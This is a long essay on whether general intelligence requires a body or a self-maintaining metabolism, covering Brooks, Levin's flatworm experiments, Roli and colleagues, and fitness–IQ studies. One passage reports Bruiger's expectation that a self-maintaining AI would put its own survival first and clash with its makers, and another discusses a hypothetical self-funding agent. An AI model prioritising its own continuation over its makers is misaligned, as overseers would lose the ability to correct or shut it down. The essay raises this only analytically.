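Conner complains that the commentary treats Hawking like a brain in a vat, when he was an embodied human who used technology to pursue his own goals. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, cites Hawking and Helen Keller as examples of embodied intelligence.

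Doctors diagnosed Hawking's motor neurone disease when he was 21, so he had already spent two decades walking and handling things. Afterwards he could still see, hear and feel. Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language by touch, from words her teacher spelled into her hand. Her life suggests that general intelligence does not depend on sight or hearing, but it is not evidence that general intelligence could develop without any senses.

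Hawking's case is still good evidence that movement is not part of general intelligence, even though it is no evidence about whether a mind needs a body to learn. In later life he chose words on a screen by twitching a cheek muscle, which shows how little movement a person needs to prove their intelligence. Someone who could not move at all might think clearly yet be unable to prove it to an examiner.

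### What a body might teach

The claim that a system needs a body to acquire general intelligence is harder to refute. One commenter at Leiter Reports argues that language models learn only which words follow which, whereas people have to navigate the material world. The thread gives an example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random. The label "ear" might point to a foot, whereas a child learns where ears are by meeting animals.

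A commenter who works in computer vision suspected an ordinary engineering problem, because developers had largely added vision to existing language models. A similar case in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) supports this diagnosis. When asked to draw a chessboard at the start of a game, ChatGPT produced a stylish but inaccurate diagram. It still had no body the next month, but its diagrams were more accurate after an upgrade.

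The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, gives a better example of something text leaves out. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they do not mention in their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions reasons like a law student rather than a judge. One reader replied that such a model lacks knowledge, not intelligence. This is a good reply, and it applies to bodies too. If a body only supplies certain facts, such as how wet sand feels, a system without one lacks some knowledge but may reason just as well.

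Besides supplying facts, a body might affect how well a system learns. Another commenter asks whether prediction and reward are enough for learning, or whether learning also depends on the older and messier systems that shape what an animal wants and notices. If it does, a system without anything like them might learn less well about every subject, even those unrelated to bodies. No one in the thread gives evidence either way.

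Conner's more general reason for thinking that intelligence needs a body is that an intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. But a program that runs its own code and reads the error messages also gets feedback, so this reason supports a need for interaction with something outside the system, not for arms and legs. *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers, mentions a preprint titled "Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment". Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for.

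### The hypothesis that embodiment is necessary

Neuroscientists and AI researchers who met for a workshop in August 2025 take the opposite view to Chen and colleagues. Their report, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), hypothesises that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for creating generally intelligent agents. It suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

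Their hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because they define embodiment broadly. An embodied system must be autonomous, sense its environment, act on it and keep its identity over time. In general they expect it to have a body with physical constraints, but the system can be biological, mechanical or simulated. A software creature in a realistic virtual world could therefore qualify without a physical body, but a chatbot that waits for questions would not.

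The requirement of a lasting identity resembles a commenter's argument at Leiter Reports that a thing must be a distinct thing before it can be intelligent. We can easily tell one dog from another because dogs have separate bodies, but it is less clear whether two conversations with GPT-5 involve one system or two. This is a problem for anyone measuring an AI system, but it calls for a rule about what counts as one system, which a developer could supply without building a robot.

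Some workshop participants explain how a body could contribute to thought. The biologist Bing Brunton notes that a brain receives information and affects the world only through the body, and that brains and bodies evolved together. The computer scientist Yiannis Aloimonos gives an example from vision. A person reading at a desk does not know the distance to each nearby object in centimetres, but knows where the objects are in the sense that they can put a finger on any of them. His group has built robots that can decide whether to go through an opening without knowing its absolute size.

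This is good evidence that a body can make some knowledge easier to acquire and use, but a system might still be able to get the same knowledge in another way, such as by measuring the opening. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that another group of neuroscientists wants the next generation of AI to have a sense of embodiment so that it reasons better and is safer. An AI system could benefit from a body in both ways without needing one to be generally intelligent.

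The workshop participants do not all have the same goal either. The computer scientist Christopher Kanan expects researchers to stop using the term AGI and to distinguish two kinds of system. One resembles the ship's computer in Star Trek, which can answer almost any question and act through software. The other is human-like AI, which Kanan thinks needs "some form of embodiment", unlike the first kind.

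### From every known case to every possible case

Fellous and colleagues rely heavily on the observation that humans and other animals, the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, all have bodies. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Every agent that everyone agrees is intelligent has a body.
2. If every known case of something has a feature, that feature is probably necessary.
3. Therefore intelligence probably requires a body.

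Premise 2 is too strong. The same reasoning would rule out the intelligent robots that Fellous and colleagues hope to build, since every agreed case of intelligence is also made of living cells. Similarly, every animal known in 1700 to fly under its own power flapped its wings, but flapping turned out not to be necessary for flight.

The known cases of intelligence are not independent of one another. Humans, dolphins and octopuses all descend from animals that had bodies long before any of them was intelligent, so they would have bodies today whether or not intelligence required one. Finding out whether the body matters would require comparing agents with bodies to agents without them.

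Language models could provide that comparison, but Fellous and colleagues distinguish simulated from actual general intelligence without giving a test for telling them apart. If a model's intelligence counts as simulated because the model has no body, then no achievement by a language model could count against their hypothesis.

Fellous and colleagues also argue that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans. They describe intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Under this description many animals are clearly intelligent, but it also limits intelligence to organisms by definition. Chen and colleagues could accept everything Fellous and colleagues report about octopuses and still reject the description.

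### Brooks and the elephant

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a more detailed evolutionary argument decades earlier. Many AI researchers at the time believed that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols, and they left others to connect the symbols to cameras and motors. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed instead that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. His title makes the point that the intelligence of elephants is worth studying even though they cannot play chess.

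Brooks's robot Herbert, which collected empty drink cans from people's desks, illustrates his claim that "the world is its own best model". One part of Herbert found a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm started searching when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert therefore needed no internal description of the office, and it would also take a can that someone handed to it.

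Like Moravec, Brooks bases his evolutionary argument on time. He dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He concludes from these dates that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings well enough to stay alive and reproduce.

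The time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty, because evolution was not directed at producing reasoning and might have taken just as long even if reasoning were easy. By Brooks's dates, a billion years also passed between the first cells and the first photosynthetic plants, but this does not show that an intelligent system has to photosynthesise.

Brooks considers another possible explanation for this history, that progress sped up because evolution had produced symbols. In that case, researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He answers that robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. This was good evidence about how to build a robot in 1990, but it left open whether a system that only had to reason would also need physical grounding.

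Brooks accepted that his hypothesis was empirical, and later evidence has gone against its strongest form. Language models learned to reason mostly from text, without first learning to walk or pick up cans. One of Google DeepMind's models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and models have gone much further since. The AI company Anthropic has also found that chat models with no robotics training can partly control robots, so some of this learning carries over to bodies.

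A defender of Brooks could reply that the models are grounded indirectly, because people with bodies wrote their training text. This is plausible, but it would still mean that a system can acquire a great deal of intelligence without having a body of its own.

### The pen and the knife

Pothos and Widdows take a position between these two views. They hold that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body. But they also want a general notion of intelligence that could apply to agents with very different bodies or with none, and they think general intelligence unlike ours is possible.

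Later in the same paper, though, they list embodiment as one of four things that intelligence requires, along with invention, inference and self-awareness. They reason that a body gives an agent needs, limits how it can learn about the world and provides facts to check its beliefs against. It is hard to see how an agent with no body could then be intelligent. Their abstract suggests a narrower reading, in which the four are ingredients of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. But the later passage is about intelligent agents in general, so this reading doesn't resolve the tension.

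Pothos and Widdows also offer a historical explanation of why people rank manual skill below thought. Western education long treated writing as the mark of intelligence. The 1854 report that led to Britain's written civil service examinations called for separating "mechanical and intellectual labour". When a boiler broke, the person who could describe the fault and order the parts seemed more intelligent than the person who mended it. Alan Turing made a similar distinction in 1950, when he proposed testing machines by typed conversation. Pothos and Widdows point out that knives did not depend on pens for their invention "but the other way round".

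Chen and colleagues suspect that people are biased in favour of bodies, while Pothos and Widdows suspect a bias against work done with the hands. Both may be right about why people hold their views, but a view that comes from bias can still be correct. Pothos and Widdows also propose judging intelligent behaviour by the complexity of the task rather than by whether it involves words or hands. By that standard, the boiler mender would get full credit for working out an unfamiliar fault.

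However, complexity cannot be the only standard. A leopard's pounce requires precise timing, and a pigeon can find its way home from more than 100 kilometres away. Yet Pothos and Widdows, like Chollet, credit inherited skills, such as a pigeon's homing or a person's walking, mostly to the species rather than to the individual.

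## Whether keeping oneself alive counts as intelligence

If inherited skills belong mostly to the species, as Pothos and Widdows hold, an individual cow deserves little credit for digesting grass. But some biologists think that cells solve problems whenever they keep a body alive, which would make metabolic competence part of intelligence. Other writers treat metabolism as a precondition for intelligence. They argue that a system has goals of its own only if it has to keep itself alive, and some conclude that no computer program can be generally intelligent.

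### How a body regulates its blood sugar

After someone eats a bowl of rice, glucose passes from the gut into the blood. Beta cells in the pancreas detect the rise and release the hormone insulin, which causes muscle and fat to take up glucose and the liver to store it as glycogen. As blood glucose falls, the beta cells release less insulin. If glucose falls too far, other cells in the pancreas release the hormone glucagon, which causes the liver to turn glycogen back into glucose. Between meals, a healthy adult's blood stays at roughly 4 to 6 millimoles of glucose per litre.

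Homeostasis means keeping an internal condition within limits by detecting changes and counteracting them. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in the same way.

Autopoiesis is the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself. Beta cells burn glucose and use the energy to rebuild their own proteins, including those that detect glucose. They therefore help to maintain themselves by regulating blood sugar, whereas a thermostat doesn't make or repair its own switch. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) calls this circular arrangement organizational closure. Enzymes and blood vessels keep the body's processes going, and those processes build the enzymes and blood vessels.

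*Bioelectric networks*, an article on electrical signalling between cells, suggests that we overlook the intelligence in such processes because our senses face outward. If we had something like a tongue inside the bloodstream, we would notice the clever things our liver and kidneys do. Perhaps, but we might also notice that these organs do much the same things every day. To decide whether this is intelligence, we need a definition of intelligence that could apply to organs.

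### Cells as problem-solvers

*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) defines intelligence as competence in navigating a space. A space is any collection of states with some measure of the distance between them, such as the positions in a room or the possible chemical mixtures in a cell, patterns of gene activity or shapes of a body. A cell that adjusts its chemistry moves through one of these spaces, much as a cat moves across a room.

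In this account, a goal is a state that a system spends energy to reach and tends to return to after a disturbance, whether or not the system is aware of it. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) define a solution as a series of possible moves that ends in a goal state. An obstacle makes some moves impossible, and the system discovers this only when those moves come within the range it can predict.

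For blood sugar, the goal is to stay in the normal range, and the moves include releasing insulin and breaking down glycogen. A long fast creates an obstacle because the liver runs out of glycogen. The liver then makes new glucose, partly from amino acids, so the body reaches the same goal by another route. This fits the psychologist William James's description of intelligence, which Fields and Levin adopt, as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it".

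Growing bodies provide more striking examples. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, its eyes and jaws move along unusual paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and form a largely normal frog's face. In newts, several cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. If experimenters make the cells very large, a single cell bends around itself to form a tubule of the same diameter.

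### Flatworms in barium

Fields and Levin's main example of problem-solving in the space of gene activity is a flatworm experiment that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019. They put the worms in barium chloride solution, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes. In about 83% of the worms, the head disintegrated within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium. Only about 2% of the gene transcripts that the researchers examined had changed in activity.

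Flatworms do not encounter barium in the wild, so they have not evolved a specific response to it. Fields and Levin add that the worms' cells multiply too slowly to adapt as bacteria might, by varying at random until a rare survivor repopulates the head. They ask how the cells found the few changes that worked.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how much better the worms did than chance. Their measure is

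K = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost of the actual search)

so a system with K = 1 does ten times better than chance, and one with K = 2 does a hundred times better. They assume that tolerance required the right combination of ten genes out of the 2,700 or so whose activity changed. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives a K of about 21.

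This figure depends heavily on the number of genes. If the right combination had involved five genes instead of ten, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. A system can also easily beat a random search without being intelligent. Someone who dials a ten-digit phone number from memory does about ten billion times better than someone dialling at random, but shows only that they remember the number. K does not distinguish a solution the worm works out from one it inherits, a distinction Chollet's definition of intelligence was designed to make.

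Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may treat barium poisoning as a case of a familiar problem, such as overexcited nerve cells, for which flatworms already have a response. This would be a simple kind of generalisation, similar to a smoke alarm responding to a fire its designers didn't foresee.

Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examined 12 barium-tolerant worms individually. Of 39,721 genes, 132 differed in activity from those of untreated worms. Ten of the 12 worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two may have had a second pattern. The researchers conclude that the worms did not arrive at many different solutions. This similarity would be expected if the response were largely built in, but also if only one or two solutions worked. The worms were clones, and the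 researchers sampled only those that had survived and fully regrown their heads, which would make the patterns look more alike.

The worms did not keep their tolerance either. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that after 30 days in fresh water, a second dose of barium destroyed their heads within 24 hours. *Physical AI* requires a robot to retain what it has worked out, and by that standard the worms gained no lasting ability. The experiment shows that living tissue can recover from a very unusual injury, but not that it can learn to solve a wide range of problems.

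### The argument that AI has no goals of its own

For Bruiger, intelligence in the biological sense is simply "the ability to survive". Bruiger also argues that a machine which doesn't maintain itself has no intelligence of its own:

1. A system has intelligence of its own only if it pursues goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to the system itself.
3. Success or failure matters only to a system that depends on its surroundings to keep producing and maintaining itself.
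4. Today's AI systems do not produce and maintain themselves.
5. Therefore their intelligence really belongs to the people who design or use them.

The conclusion is hard to accept in the case of a chess program that can beat everyone who worked on it. The programmers chose the goal of winning, but they could not have found the winning moves themselves. Bruiger may be right that the program does not care about winning, but it can lack that motive and still have the ability to win.

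Bruiger leaves open whether general intelligence could exist in a tool. Roli and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully achieve it. Their argument turns on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present in relation to its goals. To a tired walker, for example, a tree stump is a seat. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general intelligence must be able to discover new affordances.
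2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the categories and goals it starts with, and with what follows from them.
4. Therefore an algorithm cannot discover truly new affordances.
5. Organisms can, because maintaining themselves gives them needs, and their needs make some things useful to them.
6. Therefore only organisms can be fully general.

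Roli and colleagues give the example of an engine block, which can power a car, serve as a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. No one can infer from its use as a paperweight that it will crack a coconut. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but they say that unless a programmer had supplied the connection, the robot could not know that it needed something hard and sharp, and would find the answer only by luck.

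Premise 2 may well be true, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it. A program can find a new use for an object without having a list of every possible use. It can hit a coconut against various objects, check whether the coconut has opened and remember what worked. Roli and colleagues reply that some solutions take several steps, with no sign of progress until the last. This is a real difficulty, but crows and people face it too.

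They also reply that a system trained on data is limited by its designers' choice of data and of what counts as success. People have similar limits, since natural selection determined which sounds we can hear and made sugar taste good. People have still discovered ultrasound and invented artificial sweeteners.

Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions arise partly from its own history. A commenter on *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that language models have gigabytes of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. This answers the claim about history well, because two models with different weights can respond differently to the same question, but it does not show that either model needs anything.

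Mathematics is a harder case for Roli and colleagues. In 2022 they argued that mathematical discovery depends on insight and that algorithmic search does not fully capture it. AI models have since proved new theorems. Roli and colleagues could call these proofs new combinations of existing ideas, but many human proofs would also fit that description.

### From goals to generality

A system's generality depends on how much it can do, not on who chose its goals. So even if only organisms have goals of their own, other systems could still be general. An architect who designs whatever clients ask for is more versatile than one who chooses to design only lighthouses.

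Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, writes that living systems manufacture themselves and are "therefore able to set their own intrinsic goals". *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later paper from the same school of thought, argues that all organisms can turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, and that algorithms cannot fully capture this ability. But if bacteria and humans both have this ability, something else must explain most of why humans are so much more general.

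Roli and colleagues could answer that choosing goals is part of general intelligence, since setting and adjusting goals without help is one of the seven characteristics they adopt. A system that never did this would lack something. But most of the goals people choose serve larger ones, as when someone decides to learn French to get a job. A program that breaks a large task into smaller ones also chooses goals in this sense. Only its ultimate goals come from outside, and people did not choose all of their ultimate goals either.

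Human goals can also conflict with survival. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food to pursue a political aim. Metabolism may explain how creatures first came to want anything, but the hunger striker's case suggests that a creature's goal can be its own without helping to keep it alive.

### Internal regulation in AI

The neuroscientists in McNulty's article, Akila Kadambi and colleagues, want to give AI systems a version of the way the body regulates itself, without giving them a metabolism. They call this "internal embodiment" and do not think it requires engineers to copy human biology. Future systems would have internal states that track things such as uncertainty and trade-offs between resources, and these states would influence what the system does. A system with a strong enough signal of uncertainty might ask for more information instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

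Kadambi expects such systems to be safer because animals have to keep their bodies stable and avoid danger, which naturally restrains their behaviour, while today's AI has no built-in penalties of this kind. Bruiger, by contrast, expects that an AI system that had to maintain itself would put its own existence first and might come into conflict with its makers. Both could be right, because Bruiger is describing a system whose own survival is at stake, whereas Kadambi's proposal requires only signals that regulate behaviour. A signal of low confidence, for example, can make a program more careful without giving it the goal of surviving.

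This proposal treats regulation as a way of improving intelligence. If it works, engineers will have a good reason to imitate what hunger and fatigue do in animals. But they would judge the imitation by whether the system reasons and behaves better, so regulation would not count separately as intelligence.

### Five hard cases

Keeping a condition steady, producing one's own parts and doing many kinds of tasks are different abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

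| Case | Keeps a condition steady | Produces its own parts | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| Artificial pancreas | Yes, in its user | No | One task |
| Robot that rebuilds itself | Only with a human operator | No, it joins ready-made parts | Narrow |
| Software agent that pays its own bills | Yes, its bank balance | No | Possibly wide |

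A swimming bacterium alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and tumbles less often when food is becoming more plentiful. Fields and Levin count this as navigation, and Bruiger would say the intelligence is the bacterium's own because it maintains itself. Roli and colleagues think even bacteria must be able to discover new affordances, though probably in a very limited way. They infer this from their theory of evolution and do not describe a bacterium doing it. Evidence that single cells can learn is disputed. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, who found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms had not always replicated.

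Plants respond to their surroundings largely by growing, as when a seedling bends towards a window, and Fields and Levin treat this change of shape as behaviour. A plant also makes its own food from light, air and water, which no person can do. A measure of intelligence that gave enough weight to metabolic competence would therefore rank an oak above a person.

In an artificial pancreas, a device for people with diabetes, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose and a pump delivers insulin. Fields and Levin describe smart insulin pumps as "simple robots" that navigate a problem space, while Bruiger would credit the designers. If we judge by results, it would be odd to call beta cells intelligent but not the device, since both control glucose. Unlike the device, the cells depend on the body they help to regulate, but this is not a difference in how well they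 control glucose.

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) describe robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. They count this as robot metabolism only if the robot gets no physical help except from robots made of the same components, and receives only energy and more of those components. They built bars 28 centimetres long that can extend to 43 centimetres and have magnets at both ends. Six bars joined into flat shapes and then folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick to move down a slope more than 66.5% faster. It could also drop a "dead" bar and replace it.

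People controlled the robots by keyboard in all the physical experiments. Folding the tetrahedron took many attempts, during which the operator learned the controls and the researchers adjusted the surroundings. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars never formed a tetrahedron. The operator therefore supplied most of the competence that Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure would detect. The robots ran on batteries and did not make or mend the bars. Bruiger considers this an important difference from organisms, whose cells can each maintain themselves. Wyder and colleagues treat AI and physical self-maintenance as separate parts of a robot's self-sufficiency, and do not present robot metabolism as a kind of intelligence. They write that living things could grow and repair themselves long before any intelligence existed.

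Other robots have something closer to digestion. *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells* describes EcoBot-II, in which microbes broke down insects and produced electricity for the robot's movement, sensing and communication. If engineers replaced the microbes with a battery that supplied the same power, the robot could do the same tasks. It would lose some metabolic ability but be no less intelligent in the usual sense.

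A final hypothetical case is a software agent that writes programs for customers and uses the money to rent the computers it runs on. If its balance reaches zero, its host switches it off. The agent meets part of Bruiger's third premise, because its existence depends on what it does, but it doesn't produce itself, because it buys computing from other people's machines. People buy food too, but their cells turn the food into more of themselves. Roli and colleagues would also deny that the agent has goals of its own, because it is an algorithm.

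Suppose an identical agent has an owner who pays its bills. It can write the same programs and learn the same new skills, so it seems just as generally intelligent. The self-funding agent has provided some evidence of its ability, since customers were willing to pay, but its independence is a result of that ability. It might also support itself for years by selling one popular program, in which case its income would be weak evidence of general intelligence.

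### Whether competence in degrees is enough

An obvious objection to including metabolism is that it makes every living thing intelligent. Fields and Levin describe all these forms of navigation as ways of reducing prediction errors, and write that this mechanism applies even beyond living things, to every physical system stable enough for an observer to identify over time. Other researchers have modelled the global climate in the same way, so if everything with this mechanism counted as intelligent, the word would no longer distinguish a person from the climate.

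Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss a related objection from the philosopher Fred Adams, who argues that biologists stretch words such as "memory" and "decision" when they apply them to cells. Adams thinks real cognition involves internal states that represent things and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with another flatworm experiment, in which researchers altered the electrical pattern in one-headed worms. The worms looked normal until they were cut, and then they regrew with two heads. The pattern therefore specified a body that the worm did not yet have. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room also stores a temperature that the room has not yet reached.

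Fields and Levin's better reply is that competence comes in degrees. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of a dog that wants something on the other side of a fence and must first move away from it to get round the fence. Water running downhill cannot do this, so it collects behind a dam. A system that can accept a temporary setback is more competent than one that always takes the most direct route, so the theory can rank systems even if it counts nearly everything as having some competence.

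K scores can be compared only within the same problem space. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate a K of about 2 for an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food. The amoeba covers a tenth of a millimetre in about 100 seconds, while random wandering would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The flatworms' score of 21 does not show that they are more intelligent than the amoeba, because regrowing a head and finding food are different problems. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to compare amoebas, flatworms and brains on one scale, but they state that K always depends on the chosen problem space.

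To measure generality, someone would therefore have to decide how many spaces there are and how much each one counts, just as anyone applying Legg and Hutter's formula has to choose a reference machine. If chemistry, gene activity, anatomy and movement each counted as much as language, a cow could outscore a language model. If each space were instead weighted by the number of different problems in it, language might count for far more.

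### Flexible means and fixed ends

The tadpole's face and the newt's kidney fit James's description of intelligence well, because the tissue reaches a fixed goal by unusual means. But general intelligence also requires a wide range of goals. The cells that form a frog's face can form a normal face in a new way, but they cannot use the same skill to build a wing or plan a journey. Blood sugar regulation is even narrower. Beta cells have a few ways of responding to glucose, and they do not learn to control other things, such as room temperature.

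Fields and Levin's better argument for generality is that evolution reused the same mechanisms in different spaces. Cells used electrical signals to control the shape of the body long before nerve cells used them to control movement. This suggests that metabolism, growth and thought are related, but the transfer took place over many generations. It does not make an individual liver more versatile, just as the shared ancestry of fins and hands does not give a fish the dexterity of a human.

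Bruiger also distinguishes intelligence from general intelligence. Bruiger argues that natural selection favours automatic, task-specific skills in stable conditions, and that a general ability, which takes a lot of resources, becomes worthwhile only when conditions keep changing. On this view, reflexes and instincts are no less intelligent, because they help an organism survive, but they are specialised. Most metabolic regulation would seem to belong with them. Roli and colleagues' standard leads to a similar conclusion. They value metabolism because it gives an organism needs, but the ability they regard as general is seeing that an engine block could open a coconut.

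People with type 1 diabetes show the difference between a body regulating itself and a person using intelligence to regulate it. Their beta cells have largely stopped working, so many estimate the carbohydrate in each meal, allow for exercise and illness, and work out how much insulin to inject. They usually control their blood sugar less precisely than a healthy pancreas would. But they learned how to do it, often from a nurse and leaflets, and they can use the same arithmetic for other tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill.

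## Whether physical and reasoning abilities go together in humans and animals

Psychologists study general intelligence partly by checking whether people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If good reasoners also tended to have sharp hearing, steady balance or strong muscles, that would be a reason to include such physical abilities in general intelligence.

### How factor analysis finds g

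A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight-line prediction of one score from the other is no better than guessing the average. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Invented data | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Memory | Balance |
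|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Puzzles | 0.56 | – | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Memory | 0.42 | 0.48 | – | 0.06 |
| Balance | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unseen factors that could produce such a table. Here one factor is enough. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and multiplying the loadings of two tests gives the correlation between them. Loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.8 for puzzles, 0.6 for memory and 0.1 for balance reproduce every number in the table. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and puzzles is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

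Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here that is 64% for puzzles and only 1% for balance. The average is 37.5% across all four tests and about 50% without balance. A psychologist would probably name the factor after the three mental tests and treat balance as something else.

Scores on different mental tests correlate positively with one another, and g is the factor that accounts for this. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically explains around 40% of the differences in test performance. *Mitochondrial Functioning and the Relations among Health, Cognition, and Aging* cites a review of 97 studies, covering more than 50,000 people in 31 non-Western countries, in which the common factor explained 46%.

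Factor analysis does not show what causes g. A single cause might affect every test, or mental abilities might start out independent and strengthen one another as a child grows up, as when a larger vocabulary makes a mathematics lesson easier to follow. Savi, van der Maas and colleagues (2020), in *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence*, prefer an explanation based on networks of interacting abilities. Under either explanation, a physical ability that belonged with g should correlate with scores on the mental tests.

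### Hearing and movement

Sensory tests have been part of this research since Charles Spearman proposed the idea of general intelligence in 1904. People who are good at detecting tones, for example, tend to do better on memory tests and at school. This is some evidence for grouping perceptual ability with reasoning. But a listener also has to pay attention and often remember one tone while hearing the next, so the correlation may come partly from attention and memory rather than from hearing.

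The evidence on movement is more mixed. Research on military aircraft-tracking tests, mentioned earlier, suggests that psychomotor skills are largely independent of cognitive ones. But *Childhood Physical Fitness as a Predictor of Cognition and Mental Health*, which followed children for eight years, found that among 189 participants, those with faster average times in a shuttle run had higher cognitive scores at the end. The coefficient was −0.164, negative because a lower time is better. The link remained about as strong after the researchers allowed for the children's scores on a puzzle test at the start.

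The shuttle run consisted of ten five-metre lengths, so doing well required quick turns as well as speed. Distance in a standing long jump, which depends more on power, showed no link with cognition. This might mean that control of movement is more closely related to reasoning than strength is. But the margin of error for the shuttle run ran from −0.318 to −0.010, so the true link could be close to zero.

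Some mental tests also measure movement. In block design, a part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, people arrange coloured blocks by hand to match a pattern within a time limit. *Muscle Mitochondrial Oxidative Capacity and Cognitive Decline Over up to a Decade* (Tian, Ambegaonkar and Ferrucci, 2026) includes a pegboard test of manual dexterity in its overall cognitive score. If that score correlated with skill at threading needles, part of the correlation would come from both measuring manual dexterity.

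### Fitness and strength in Swedish conscripts

By far the largest of these studies compared two physical qualities. In *Cardiovascular fitness is associated with cognition in young adulthood*, Åberg and colleagues (2009) analysed the records of 1,221,727 men born between 1950 and 1976 who had enlisted for military service in Sweden at 18. The men had pedalled an exercise bike to measure their cardiovascular fitness, or how well the heart and lungs supply the body with oxygen during exertion.

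They had also taken the Swedish conscription intelligence tests, which *Adolescent intelligence and imaging-detected atherosclerosis in middle age* (2026) describes as four standardized pen-and-paper tests, including logical reasoning and spatial ability. *Muscle strength in adolescent men and risk of cardiovascular disease events* (Timpka, Petersson and colleagues, 2014) reports that examiners measured strength by testing how hard conscripts could grip, bend an elbow and straighten a knee.

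Fitter men had higher intelligence scores. After Åberg and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the men, each extra point of fitness was associated with an extra 0.172 points of intelligence. Muscle strength was not associated with cognitive performance. The Los Angeles Times article *Fit teens could be smarter teens* (2009) instead describes a weak link between strength and overall intelligence, but the difference hardly matters here because even a trivial correlation can be statistically detectable in a sample of more than a million.

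The results were similar within 1,432 pairs of identical twins, who have the same genes and usually the same upbringing. Family wealth is therefore unlikely to be the only reason fitness and intelligence went together. Åberg and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the link to experiences that twins do not share, and less than 15% to heredity. Changes in fitness between the ages of 15 and 18 also predicted intelligence at 18. Exercise may have helped the men think better, but nobody assigned them to exercise, and a long illness could have lowered both scores.

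Smaller studies disagree about cardiorespiratory fitness but not about strength. Like the Swedish study, *Association of Physical Fitness with Intelligence and Academic Achievement in Adolescents* (2020) finds that cardiorespiratory fitness goes with intelligence, but it finds no such link for strength or flexibility. The eight-year study of children found no link between cognition and either cardiorespiratory or muscular fitness.

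The Swedish results support leaving strength, which Hendrycks and colleagues would count as a quality of the actuators, out of general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about skill. Someone can squeeze a handle hard and still be clumsy, and pedalling a stationary bike requires little coordination. Neither test requires anything like the falcon's steering. Cardiovascular fitness looks more like a precondition for intelligence than a part of it, because the brain needs the oxygen that the heart and lungs supply.

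### Geary's hypothesis about mitochondria

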